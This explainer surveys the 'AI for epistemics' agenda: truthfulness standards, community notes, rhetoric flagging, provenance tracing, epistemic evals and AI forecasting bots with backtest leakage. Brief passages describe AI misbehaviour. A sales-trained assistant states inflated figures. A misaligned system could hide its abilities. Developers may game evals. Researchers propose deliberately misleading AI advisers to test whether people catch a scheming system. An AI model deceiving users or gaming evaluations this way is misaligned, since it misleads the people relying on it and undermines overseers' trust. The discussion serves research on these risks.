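# AI for Epistemics: The Proposal to Use AI to Help Societies Find Out What Is True

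## What is AI for epistemics, and why do its proponents think it matters?

AI for epistemics is a research and building agenda that aims to make AI systems more truthful and to use AI to help people and institutions form accurate beliefs. Epistemics here means how people, groups and AI systems work out what to believe, including how scientists establish a finding, how analysts forecast an election, and how a claim spreads and who checks it. Proponents want developers to train and test AI systems so that their answers lead users towards the truth. The agenda also covers epistemic tools, which are products or services meant to help their users form more accurate beliefs, such as a program that traces a quoted statistic back to the study it came from. Much of the work in both areas is still only proposed.

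The agenda comes from a small group of researchers, most of whom have published with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2021 Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues wrote *Truthful AI*, a report on standards against AI falsehoods. In January 2024 Finnveden published a list of possible projects, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), and in August an argument about priorities, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt placed epistemic tools within a wider class of protective applications in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Descriptions of particular tools followed from December 2025, starting with Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics; Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar joined as authors, as Forethought's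 *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page shows. In April 2026 Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden reviewed the work so far in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, and Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt did so in a Forethought essay on how AI might improve or damage epistemics. None of the twelve items in Forethought's newsletter between 17 October and 18 November 2026 had epistemics in its title.

Two of the three goals that Finnveden set for the agenda in August 2024 are good norms for AI systems that do original research and good norms for AI systems that answer people's questions. Operators of research systems would disclose how a system reached its results, nobody would censor those results without strong reason, and as many parties as possible would have a technically competent institution they trust to check the methods. For example, groups with different political affiliations might each train a truth-seeking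 system and see whether the systems' conclusions converge. For systems that answer questions, Finnveden wants independent evaluators to publish reports on how truthful the popular ones are.

The remaining, technical goal is for AI systems to have high epistemic capabilities relative to their other capabilities. Finnveden makes three comparisons. AI should be good at persuading people of true things relative to its skill at persuading them of anything. It should be useful for understanding and predicting the world relative to its usefulness for building new technologies. And developers should be able to use what a system knows for their own purposes, since a system that can use knowledge its developers cannot access could surprise them.

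### AI and the work of finding things out

The case for AI for epistemics starts from a prediction that AI will come to do most of a society's work of producing knowledge and passing it on. Finnveden expects AI to do much more research than the people it replaces, because software is easy to copy. A question that now gets a week of one analyst's time could get the equivalent of years. People today tend to agree where the evidence is overwhelming, and Finnveden thinks the additional research could produce overwhelming evidence on much harder questions.

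Experimenters can also control what information an AI system is given, which they can hardly do with a person. They can train a system on text from before a certain date, ask it about later events, and compare ways of reasoning by how often each gets the answer right. That would bring the study of judgement close to an experimental science.

The clearest support for the prediction so far comes from forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, though, which isn't true of answers to most questions in ethics or many in policy. The same automation could also remove the pressure on groups to hold accurate beliefs. So far they have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but if they hand their decisions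 over to AI, their own beliefs could deteriorate without any loss of power. Finnveden finds it hard to rule out that this pressure has mattered a good deal.

### Avoidable errors

Finnveden argues that better beliefs matter because most catastrophic risk from AI comes from "unforced errors", meaning mistakes that no opponent compelled. Very few powerful people want AI systems to seize control from humanity, but Finnveden thinks many of them underestimate the chance that this will happen. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. The same argument applies to human extinction from other causes, which almost nobody in power wants either.

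Nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing these problems before or after it becomes capable of causing them. This weakens the case for leaving them to future AI systems, an argument Finnveden takes seriously and has used elsewhere as a reason to postpone some kinds of work.

The halving is one researcher's judgement, and it assumes that people actually hold accurate beliefs, which is harder to achieve than giving them accurate tools. According to Finnveden, political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today even where evidence and skilled labour are plentiful, and making evidence easier to obtain would not remove those incentives. A reader commenting on Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt's essay for Forethought goes further, suggesting that most of the task may be getting people to want an accurate picture at all, since people who feel threatened adopt beliefs that bind them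 to their allies.

Correct beliefs also do not always lead to good actions. A company can judge the danger correctly and still race ahead because its rivals will. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a separate problem and propose separate tools for it, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification. Forethought's February 2026 overview of the design sketches also allows that the challenges might prove insurmountable even for a society that saw them clearly. The figure is therefore better read as an estimate of how much harm mistaken beliefs do than as a forecast of how much harm the agenda would prevent.

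### Why early choices might persist

Proponents think the work should not wait because they expect path dependence, meaning that early choices will affect society's epistemics long afterwards. The simplest mechanism is a feedback loop. People often choose the truth when the choice is presented clearly, but they use their existing methods to judge new ones, so those who start with poor methods cannot easily tell which new methods are better. Reputation also takes time to build. An institution that hopes to be trusted in ten years may need to start its track record today, and whoever fills a niche early may keep a semi-permanent advantage.

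Finnveden's most distinctive mechanism is a "veil of ignorance". On many disputed questions, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour. People who believe their present views will expect a reliable method to confirm them, so they may agree now to give such methods weight. Once the results contradict their views, they have a motive to deny that the methods work. Finnveden applies this to government by suggesting a non-partisan agency, modelled on the US Congressional Budget Office, that would use frontier AI to advise on policy. Legislators could agree to it most easily before they know what it will conclude. The weakness is that those who dislike its conclusions could later abandon the agreement.

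Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt add two feedback loops that are specific to AI. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so inaccuracies can pass from one generation to the next. Users also learn what to expect from early systems, and those expectations determine what kinds of later systems sell. As historical precedents, they cite the Enlightenment, when good methods helped people find better ones, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives.

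They also concede that several forces push the other way:

| Self-correcting force | Why Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to weaken it |
|---|---|
| Keeping beliefs distorted takes human effort and willing accomplices, and each further distortion galvanises opposition. Keeping standards high takes effort too. | Automated labour makes it cheap to go on pushing in the same direction. |
| People and institutions adapt: deceivers grow subtler when epistemics improve, and the public finds new ways to check claims when they worsen. | Adaptation happens at human speed, while AI changes the environment much faster. |
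| People are not infinitely suggestible, and reality and foreign communities limit how far beliefs can drift. | AI may make it harder to reach outside sources, which lowers the floor. |
| Complexity and irreducible uncertainty limit how good epistemics can get. | AI tools could handle more complexity, and present practice is probably far from the limit. |

The argument about speed matters most, but it is less one-sided than it looks because automated checking also runs at machine speed. Newspapers, ministries and schools are still slow to decide to adopt it, so the argument depends on how quickly institutions take up new tools. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt suggest in a footnote that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement. In their example, improvement would depend on tools that favour the defender, since politicians can learn subtler rhetoric but will struggle to fake the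 origin of a claim.

The historical evidence for the thesis is only moderate. Cults are small and surrounded by sceptics. The two propaganda states the essay mentions, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, did enormous harm but were far from permanent, lasting twelve years and almost seventy. Finnveden calls the arguments for path dependence less solid than those for the importance of epistemics, which seems right.

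### The order in which capabilities arrive

A separate argument needs no lasting effect at all. Differential development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-creating ones, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply it to particular uses of AI. Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive at date *D*, and that the protective capability which answers it would arrive later, at date *P*. Extra work that brings the protective capability forward by a time *s* reverses the order whenever

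*P* − *D* < *s*.

When AI progresses quickly, many such pairs may arrive close together, and then getting the protective tool a few months earlier can be enough to change the order. It would not change the order if the tool was going to arrive first anyway, or several years too late, although people would still have the tool for longer.

The size of *s* depends on the application. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it might be only weeks or months for tools with an obvious commercial use, and many months or even years for tools that are harder to imagine or sell. They name four ways to gain this time. Builders can collect training data and write tests of quality, improve the software around an existing model, persuade whoever controls computing power to allocate some of it to the application, or remove obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a poor interface or an untrusted brand. A team can do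 most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires agreement among many parties.

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concluded from this that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field should make such applications their focus now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. The 30% figure covers epistemic tools, coordination tools, and tools aimed at single dangers, such as automated AI safety research and the screening of synthetic DNA orders for pandemic viruses. They give reasons for the figure (the leverage of directing large amounts of AI labour, the small number of people in the area, and the ease of working in parallel) but no calculation and no separate share for epistemic tools.

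### Would the tools arrive anyway?

The market might advance this agenda without help from philanthropists and researchers, because companies want accurate AI and larger models tend to be more accurate. Finnveden agrees that a lot of work that improves results in the short run will not matter after a couple of years, and proposes two criteria for work that lasts. The first draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a recurring pattern in AI research in which general methods that exploit more computing power overtake methods that build in human knowledge. Durable projects should therefore use growing computing power and tackle problems that more of it will not solve by default. The second criterion is to avoid problems that industry already has huge incentives to work on, such as making AI agents more capable in general.

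One project that Finnveden thinks passes is a system that writes thousands of forecasting questions and later resolves them by reading the news, which turns computing power into training data. Another is "past-casting", in which researchers test a model on past events it doesn't know about. A news article with an old date may contain a later correction that reveals the outcome, so one research team restricted its system to a few websites with reliable dates. Training a model on all its text in chronological order would help, but a developer has to commit to that before an expensive training run begins, so someone needs to run small trials early. Finnveden also favours experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth and which mislead them. These take human time, and no later model can run them retrospectively.

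Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) give a similar answer. Markets may take a year or two to fill a gap, and a temporary lead is worth having if it comes at a critical moment. Builders can also choose applications that the market rewards poorly and focus on good datasets, which stay useful longer than software built around any single model.

Events since then have partly vindicated the objection. Startups now sell specialised AI forecasters, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind them. Charitable money spent on improving accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions would therefore have gained only a short lead. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden had anticipated this by April 2026, when they wrote for Forethought that investors were probably already willing to fund forecasting, and recommended work on data instead, including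 models with strict historical cut-offs. Companies probably have much less commercial incentive to build tools whose quality is harder to score, such as aids to philosophical reasoning, so the case for outside effort is stronger there.

Short-lived work might still help indirectly, because an early demonstration can show governments and AI companies what is coming and prompt them to invest. Finnveden is only mildly enthusiastic about this route, because it is unclear whether a specialised demonstration would persuade anyone not already persuaded by a general sense of AI progress.

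### Does better reasoning speed up dangerous capabilities?

The opposite worry is that epistemic tools will work too well and speed up AI progress in general, leaving less time to prepare for it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt divide the applications into two groups. Some, like negotiation tools, are far from core AI research. They may speed progress up by making investors a little more excited, and slow it down by drawing some talented people away from other AI work, but the net effect is likely to be very small. Others, such as automated research, could speed up AI progress significantly. For these, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose weighing the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if progress were slower. They leave the answer open, since people disagree about how harmful faster progress is.

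Finnveden relies on a different distinction, between work that adds to what a model can do and work that elicits what it can already do, so that people can use and inspect it. For example, an AI system trained to predict share prices might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, while its developers see only the prices it predicts. Finnveden argues that eliciting this hidden knowledge reduces risk, because a misaligned system could probably use its hidden abilities whether or not people had found them. This is a reason to favour scalable oversight, which is research on methods that let people check AI work they could not easily judge unaided.

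Finnveden also thinks that understanding and building draw on different methods. People who build technology usually get quick feedback from experiments and can use precise mathematical models, while someone forecasting a treaty's effects has to combine messy evidence from several fields and correct for political bias. Techniques that help with understanding might therefore help less with building. Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to each of these contrasts.

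But research is largely a matter of epistemics. A good researcher identifies the problem, knows how far to trust earlier results and notices when an inference fails. A model that improved at all of these things would also be a better AI researcher, and training it to reason well where feedback is scarce looks more like adding an ability than uncovering one. Finnveden grants that training models on forecasting and strategy would do some of each, and expects, though without full confidence, that it would reduce hidden capabilities on balance. Nobody has yet measured the net effect. Finnveden's distinction between adding and uncovering abilities is a better defence of some projects than of others. A tool that uses an existing model to trace sources adds almost nothing to what that model can do, but it would be hard to stop AI laboratories from using a general method for better reasoning.

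### From model quality to trust

The agenda's priorities have changed as models have improved. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote in April 2026 that the quality of the underlying AI systems had been the main bottleneck two years earlier. They thought many useful tools could by then probably run on existing models, but too few people were putting serious effort into building them. They expect that shortage to ease too, because once AI systems can do most of the design, engineering and testing, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to produce strong tools quickly. This would favour wealthy organisations, whose interests may differ from the public's. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest that poorer organisations with better incentives might do the most good by publishing evaluations of other people's tools.

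Proponents also expect lack of trust to become a bigger bottleneck. Even a good tool is useful only if people adopt it. People adopt tools they trust, and adoption leads others to trust them too, so the early tools may shape what everyone relies on later, whether or not they deserve that influence.

The hardest bottleneck is knowing what counts as good output. AI coding agents became strong partly because a program either runs or fails, which gives developers a clear signal to train against. Forecasts provide a comparable signal after some delay. For a tool meant to clarify a concept, no one has a reliable way to tell a real clarification from one that merely satisfies the reader. Most tools can become fairly useful without one by relying on the underlying model's general good judgment. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect the lack of a clear signal to become a problem when builders try to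 make a tool excellent. Human judges could provide that signal, but their time will become relatively more expensive as AI takes over other work. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want people to start now on collecting examples of wise decisions and recording how researchers talk through a problem, because more AI labour may not speed up these tasks by much.

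## What should truthful AI and the proposed tools do?

The agenda's oldest proposal is a standard for what AI systems may state. It targets falsehoods that can arise without anyone intending them. If training rewards a system for selling products, the system will tend to say what sells, whether or not it is true. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls AI falsehoods "lies" when some process actively selects them in this way. A single system could tell personalised lies to millions of people.

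### Judging the statement

Courts often ask whether a human speaker meant to deceive, and they can hold a company's employees personally liable for lies. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues doubt that either approach would work for AI, since it is unclear what an AI system intends and it can't be punished like an employee. They also considered a standard based on harm, but an evaluator would have to trace a statement's effects long after the conversation ended, and would miss victims who never learned that they had been deceived. They therefore propose checking the statement itself against the facts. They think AI systems can be held to a higher standard than people, because they are easier to monitor and their freedom to lie matters less.

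Truthfulness in this sense differs from honesty, which only requires a system to say what it believes. Suppose a company trains an assistant to sell air purifiers that remove 60% of airborne viruses, and rewards it for every sale. Versions of the assistant that believe the figure is 99% sell more, so training favours that belief. When the assistant tells a customer "99%", it is being honest but untruthful, and even an inspector who could read its beliefs would find no lie. A rule that required only honesty would leave this loophole open, and it would also force evaluators to settle what it means for an AI system to believe something.

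No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard forbids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The assistant's claim would be negligent if an independent laboratory had published the 60% figure, but false without being negligent if the manufacturer had forged its test results well enough to fool every AI system then available. The minimum standard can rise over time, because better systems can recognise more errors.

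Evaluators could penalise overconfidence on questions they cannot settle. They would treat a flat claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment as negligent, but accept a statement that gave the speaker's reading of the evidence and mentioned the disagreement. This works less well when people dispute whether a question is open, as partisans often do.

Enforcement would begin with training. Developers could filter the text a system learns from, have it retrieve facts from trusted sources, and have people reward truthful answers. Before release, a certification body would test whether the system stays truthful across many situations. After release, an adjudication body would rule on statements that someone had challenged. Its rulings could supply new test cases for the certifiers and new training examples for developers. Companies might set up these bodies voluntarily, or governments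 might do so by law. As AI answers go beyond what human evaluators know, the evaluators will find them harder to judge, and Evans and colleagues suggest that other AI systems could help.

A standard for explicit claims misses a good deal of manipulation, since a seller can mislead with a true anecdote or a well-chosen omission. One critic argued in an online discussion that the standard could make matters worse, because systems with a motive to manipulate would rely more on the methods still open to them, and users would trust those systems more for having met the standard. A partial remedy is for users to ask the system whether it has just misled them, since the standard would cover its reply, but they would have to think of asking.

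### Who decides what is true?

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship and propaganda. Even without capture, an official method of settling questions could become entrenched and prevent a society from correcting its mistakes. Their main safeguard is to forbid only egregious untruths and leave AI systems free to disagree about the rest. They also suggest having several evaluators, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets, because a large and scattered group of contributors is harder to capture than one office. They concede that having more bodies makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

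Readers who debated the report online found this too hopeful. One pointed out that open-source projects and prediction markets handle questions whose answers can be checked fairly soon, such as whether a program works, but no such test settles why two social groups have different outcomes in life. Another thought that biased groups had already captured almost every influential evaluator to some degree, so the best reason for having several was the hope that one might escape capture.

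The most worrying version of the objection is that people would believe systems that repeated an official line if prestigious bodies certified them, whereas they might learn to disbelieve AI systems that said whatever attracted attention. When a reader raised this in *AMA on Truthful AI*, a public question session, Cotton-Barratt, Evans and co-authors (2021) replied that some regulation was likely anyway once AI systems had repeatedly deceived people, and that it would be better if its designers could draw on careful earlier work. They also doubted that people would learn to distrust AI in general, because wildly unreliable systems are not very useful and some people find a fluent style convincing.

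In the online debate, the report's defenders answered that the standards could be opt-in. People would choose whether to use a certified system and which of several competing evaluators to rely on. The rules could also be stricter for a system that assesses nuclear safety than for a language tutor. The defenders added that many questions people ask AI systems, such as those about chemistry, software or a doctor's training, have little to do with politics.

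This reply deals with the danger of a single censor, but a company that profits from false statements has little reason to opt in, and users who want agreement can pick an evaluator that shares their politics. One critic expected each major ideology to end up with its own AI systems. Competition would favour accurate evaluators only if people could see which ones were accurate, for instance from their records on questions whose answers later became known. The proposal is therefore much stronger for factual questions without political stakes than for the disputes that make people want an arbiter.

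### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

The five tools Forethought sketched in December 2025 depend less on an official judge. They would attach information to claims, speakers and AI systems, and leave readers to decide what to do with it. Other sketches in the series cover tools for individual decision-making, strategic awareness and coordination.

The first, "community notes for everything", would extend a feature of the social network X to the whole web. On X, users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. In the extended version, an AI system would write the note and link it to a longer report with sources. A second AI system would predict whether a broad range of the page's readers would find the note helpful. If it predicts that they would, the reader's browser would show the note at once, and actual readers' ratings would then be used to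 check the prediction. Forethought estimates that covering a tweet might take 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) and cost one to ten cents with a high-quality model, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers.

The approval rule on X is an example of bridging-based ranking, which promotes content that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula when the feature still had that name and X was still Twitter. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*:

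*r̂*(*u*, *n*) = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this particular rater is. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ captures viewpoint, and is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The note appears if *i*ₙ is high enough, which in the 2022 version meant at least 0.40. The program has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar values of *f*ᵤ.

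In a hypothetical example, two notes have 100 ratings each, with "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and they fall into two camps, with *f*ᵤ = +1 in one and −1 in the other.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +1 camp | 95 helpful | 45 helpful, 5 somewhat helpful |
| Ratings from the −1 camp | 5 not helpful | 45 helpful, 5 somewhat helpful |
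| Average rating | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note, *i*ₙ | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the second, which matches the ratings without any general helpfulness. For note B, viewpoint doesn't explain the high ratings, so they must come from the helpfulness term *i*ₙ, and the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for everyone. Only note B appears. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% helpful ratings, would have shown both. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same general pattern, in which a divisive note gets a large viewpoint term and a small helpfulness term, and a bridging note gets the reverse.

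The rule's main weakness is that it measures agreement, which is only indirect evidence of truth. Both camps can share a mistake, and one camp can reject an accurate correction. The formula also accounts only for disagreements it can represent. X places every rater on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that split raters least on the second division and 11.7% of those that split them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and designers have to choose whether a note should need to bridge both divisions. But a model with a single line cannot record that people with opposite attitudes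 to institutions agreed about a note.

Extending the system to every website would also leave it short of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes fewer notes in its smallest language communities mainly because notes there receive fewer ratings. Most web pages have far fewer readers than a popular post, so the wider system would have to rely heavily on AI predictions of what people would have said.

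### Flagging rhetoric sentence by sentence

Community notes deal with fairly blatant cases, and rhetoric highlighting would cover smaller ones, such as a loaded phrase, a selective quotation or a citation that doesn't support its sentence. In Forethought's sketch, the tool breaks a text into its explicit and implied claims and retrieves the relevant passages from the works it cites. Classifiers then look for particular kinds of rhetorical trick, and the tool estimates how much each one matters. It underlines the few worth showing and gives a one-line explanation for each. Writers could also run the tool on a draft before publishing it.

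The main obstacle is cost. Forethought's example is a person who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, 5 model calls a sentence and 1,000 tokens a call:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens an hour

Forethought estimated that an hour's reading would cost at least $1 at December 2025 prices, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. The cost is always three times the price of a million tokens, so $1 corresponds to about 33 cents per million. For notes on tweets, Forethought gave a figure of one to ten cents per 1,000 tokens, or $10 to $100 per million. At that price, an hour's reading would cost $30 to $300. The $1 estimate therefore applies to cheap models, and good ones cost at least thirty times as much. A tenfold fall in prices would lower the range to between 10 cents and $30 an hour.

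Sharing the analysis would save even more. If 10,000 people read the same 30 pages, a $300 analysis costs three cents a reader. Sharing suits newspapers and government reports much better than private email. Forethought also thinks that 5 calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence is probably excessive, and a single call would cut the cost to a fifth. Even with cheaper models, it would still be hard to decide what counts as manipulation. An emotional description of a famine may be fair, and a tool that underlined it would teach readers to distrust fair writing.

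### Scoring people and AI systems

A reliability tracking tool would collect a public figure's past statements, date them, and sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did. Users would see a separate score for each type and could inspect the scoring method. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, and says that early prototypes exist.

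The scores would depend heavily on disputable choices. Politicians often speak vaguely, and Forethought's best guess is to score a vague statement by averaging over its plausible readings, weighted by likelihood. On controversial topics, users could choose which sources to trust, but then two users might see opposite scores for the same senator, who would no longer have a shared reputation to protect. People could also protect their scores by saying only dull things or deleting old posts, so the tool would have to track those habits too. People it rated badly would have strong reason to attack it, sue its makers or launch a friendlier rival.

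Evaluators can go further with AI systems, because they can ask a system the same question thousands of times with small changes. Epistemic virtue evals are proposed tests of whether a system is calibrated, clear, unbiased and free of flattery and manipulation. In one method, the flip test, an evaluator describes a dispute between two companies, records the system's verdict, and then swaps the names but changes nothing else. If the verdict shifts whenever the system's developer is involved, the system is biased towards its developer. Swapping the user's apparent opinion in the same way tests for flattery. A flip test detects only unequal treatment, so a system that is equally wrong about both companies will pass.

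Calibration tests check whether events that a system calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The sketch recommends proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it actually believes. One such rule penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 70%, saying "70%" gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to "90%" raises the average penalty to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

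"Pedantic mode" is meant to catch statements that are true but misleading, a problem the 2021 standard left open. An evaluator extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to an answer and scores each against sources. Suppose an answer includes the claim that a drug "halves the risk of a stroke", when the risk fell from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The claim is literally true, but it would lose marks because a reader could take it to mean that the drug prevents many strokes. A precise answer would give both numbers.

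The main weakness of all these tests is that developers will train their systems to score well on them, so a high score may come to mean little. Forethought therefore suggests changing the methods from time to time. It expects few members of the public to look at the rankings, but hopes to reach journalists and developers, since developers tend to improve what they can measure.

### Following a claim to its source

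Provenance tracing means following a claim back through its sources to the original evidence. The other tools could eventually become parts of it. The system would split documents into single claims and label each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow citations backwards and infer likely links where a writer had given none. A scoring program would then estimate how reliable each claim was from the quality of its sources, adjusting for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite each other. For example, if ten newspapers repeat a figure from one press release, the reader would see that all ten reports share a single source. A public database would store the results, and people could endorse or dispute any single link.

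Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to tracing claims back to their sources, but errors accumulate along a chain. If a model identifies each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The bigger difficulty is that builders would get little feedback while making the important design choices, because the system is most useful once it covers a great deal of material. They could start with parts that are useful alone, such as a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. Tracing might also change how developers build AI systems, because the database would rate an AI answer without sources as weak evidence.

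### Making honesty pay

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people choose to say, rather than from help to individual readers. It contrasts two equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves once established. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements by identifiable people are essentially honest. A suspected lie stands out, someone finds it worth investigating, and others think less of the liar, so people usually do better by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie so often that nobody is surprised by a lie or bothers to punish it, and an honest speaker gains little. Forethought compares this to corruption, which is also hard to give up where everyone else practises it.

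A simple inequality shows where the tools could help and where they might not. A lie pays when

*g* > *p* × *c*

where *g* is the gain from the lie, *p* the chance of exposure and *c* the cost of being exposed. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 50, lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%, and cheap automated checking could easily push it above that. But if voters or customers hardly care and the cost is 5, lying pays even when exposure is certain. All five tools act mainly on *p*. They can raise *c* only indirectly, by making lies rare enough to shock people again, and partisans may go on forgiving their own side.

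The tools also have to reach people who would never look for them. An "epistemic guardian angel" might be sold the way antivirus software is, but Forethought also proposes building the tools into browsers and social networks, or supplying them to experts. Millions of people get better weather forecasts because meteorologists use satellite data that hardly anyone else looks at. Journalists and analysts could pass on the benefits of provenance tracing in the same way, and a politician who knew that reporters used it would have a reason to be careful even if no voter had heard of it.

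## Which tools have been built, and how well do they work?

Of the proposed tools, forecasting tools have the best evidence of how well they work, because people can eventually check forecasts against what happened. Developers have also built tools that check facts, help groups agree and search research papers. Many tests of these other tools have measured whether people liked the output, which is much weaker evidence that it was accurate.

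### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters, or bots, consist of a general-purpose language model and software that searches the news, passes the results to the model along with the question, and asks for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests for bots and enters some of its own, uses a short prompt. The prompt asks the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that things usually stay as they are.

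Stronger bots repeat the process several times, often with models from different companies, and take the median forecast. Many then recalibrate the result to correct for the bot's past errors. If its forecasts have been too cautious, for example, the software moves them further from 50%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, the five best bots with such software in autumn 2025 scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same kind of model without it. The models themselves were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software raised scores by roughly as much as nine months of model improvement.

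### Learning from questions that resolve

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought proposes training AI models to forecast better, with a different method for each time range. To predict the next day's news, a model would train on questions that AI systems write and resolve themselves. These would provide so much data that the model could learn rules of thumb nobody could put into words.

Events one to twelve months away provide less data than nearer ones. For these, researchers would tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they had done so, and train later models on whatever worked best. The outcomes of forecasts more than a year ahead would come too late to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. Finnveden wants to use the one-to-twelve-month questions as a "lab" for learning how to do this. The lessons would have to make sense to people. If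 arguments from analogy usually led to bad six-month forecasts, people could be wary of them in a twenty-year forecast too. But if a 100,000-word prompt produced good six-month forecasts and nobody knew why, people would have little reason to trust it for twenty-year ones.

The same lab could make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible about medium-range questions and test whether people notice. If people ended up with terrible forecasts, they should assume that a scheming AI system could also mislead them about the long term.

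Developers have built some of the earlier stages. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a contest with automatically generated questions that resolve quickly, and 54% of the bot makers it surveyed found the contest useful for improving their bots. Other developers train models directly on resolved questions. Foresight-32B, a small model trained this way, got a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen, while a much larger model without the training got 0.211. The Brier score averages the squared penalty used in calibration tests, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The start-up Mantic retrained an open model until it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both results come from tests on past events, and such tests can have flaws that are easy to miss.

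### Leaked answers

Past-casting, or backtesting, works only if the forecaster cannot find out what happened. A dispute about this began in 2024 with the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, which presented a bot as better than human forecasters. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, the bot's Brier score was 0.0934 and the human crowd's was 0.0952. However, the researchers had recalibrated only the bot's forecasts. Without recalibration, the bot scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd.

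The bot also read news articles found through a search engine, with a date filter to exclude later ones. A commenter on the forum post *AI forecasting bots incoming* doubted that such filters work, after trying a search about an Israeli attack on Iran, one of the announcement's own examples. Another forecasting researcher, Danny Halawi, found that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. A reply from the forecasting company FutureSearch, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, called claims of this kind misleading. The bot's makers responded that they had used "superhuman" to mean roughly as accurate as the crowd, not better than people in every respect.

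In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) later measured how often the filters fail. They collected about 100 web pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using Google's filter to exclude anything after the question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and the figure for DuckDuckGo was 55%. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a 2017 missile database that its editors updated until 2023. Others had old text beside new links. For example, a 2016 article about North Korea revealed the answer to a question about missile launches because its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

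El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions:

| What the model could read | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| No pages | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 |

The leaks made a forecaster that was barely better than a coin toss look excellent. Earlier backtests may have gained less from leaks, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions with known leaks and gave the model only the leaking pages. The same model also judged which pages leaked, although it agreed fairly well with human judges.

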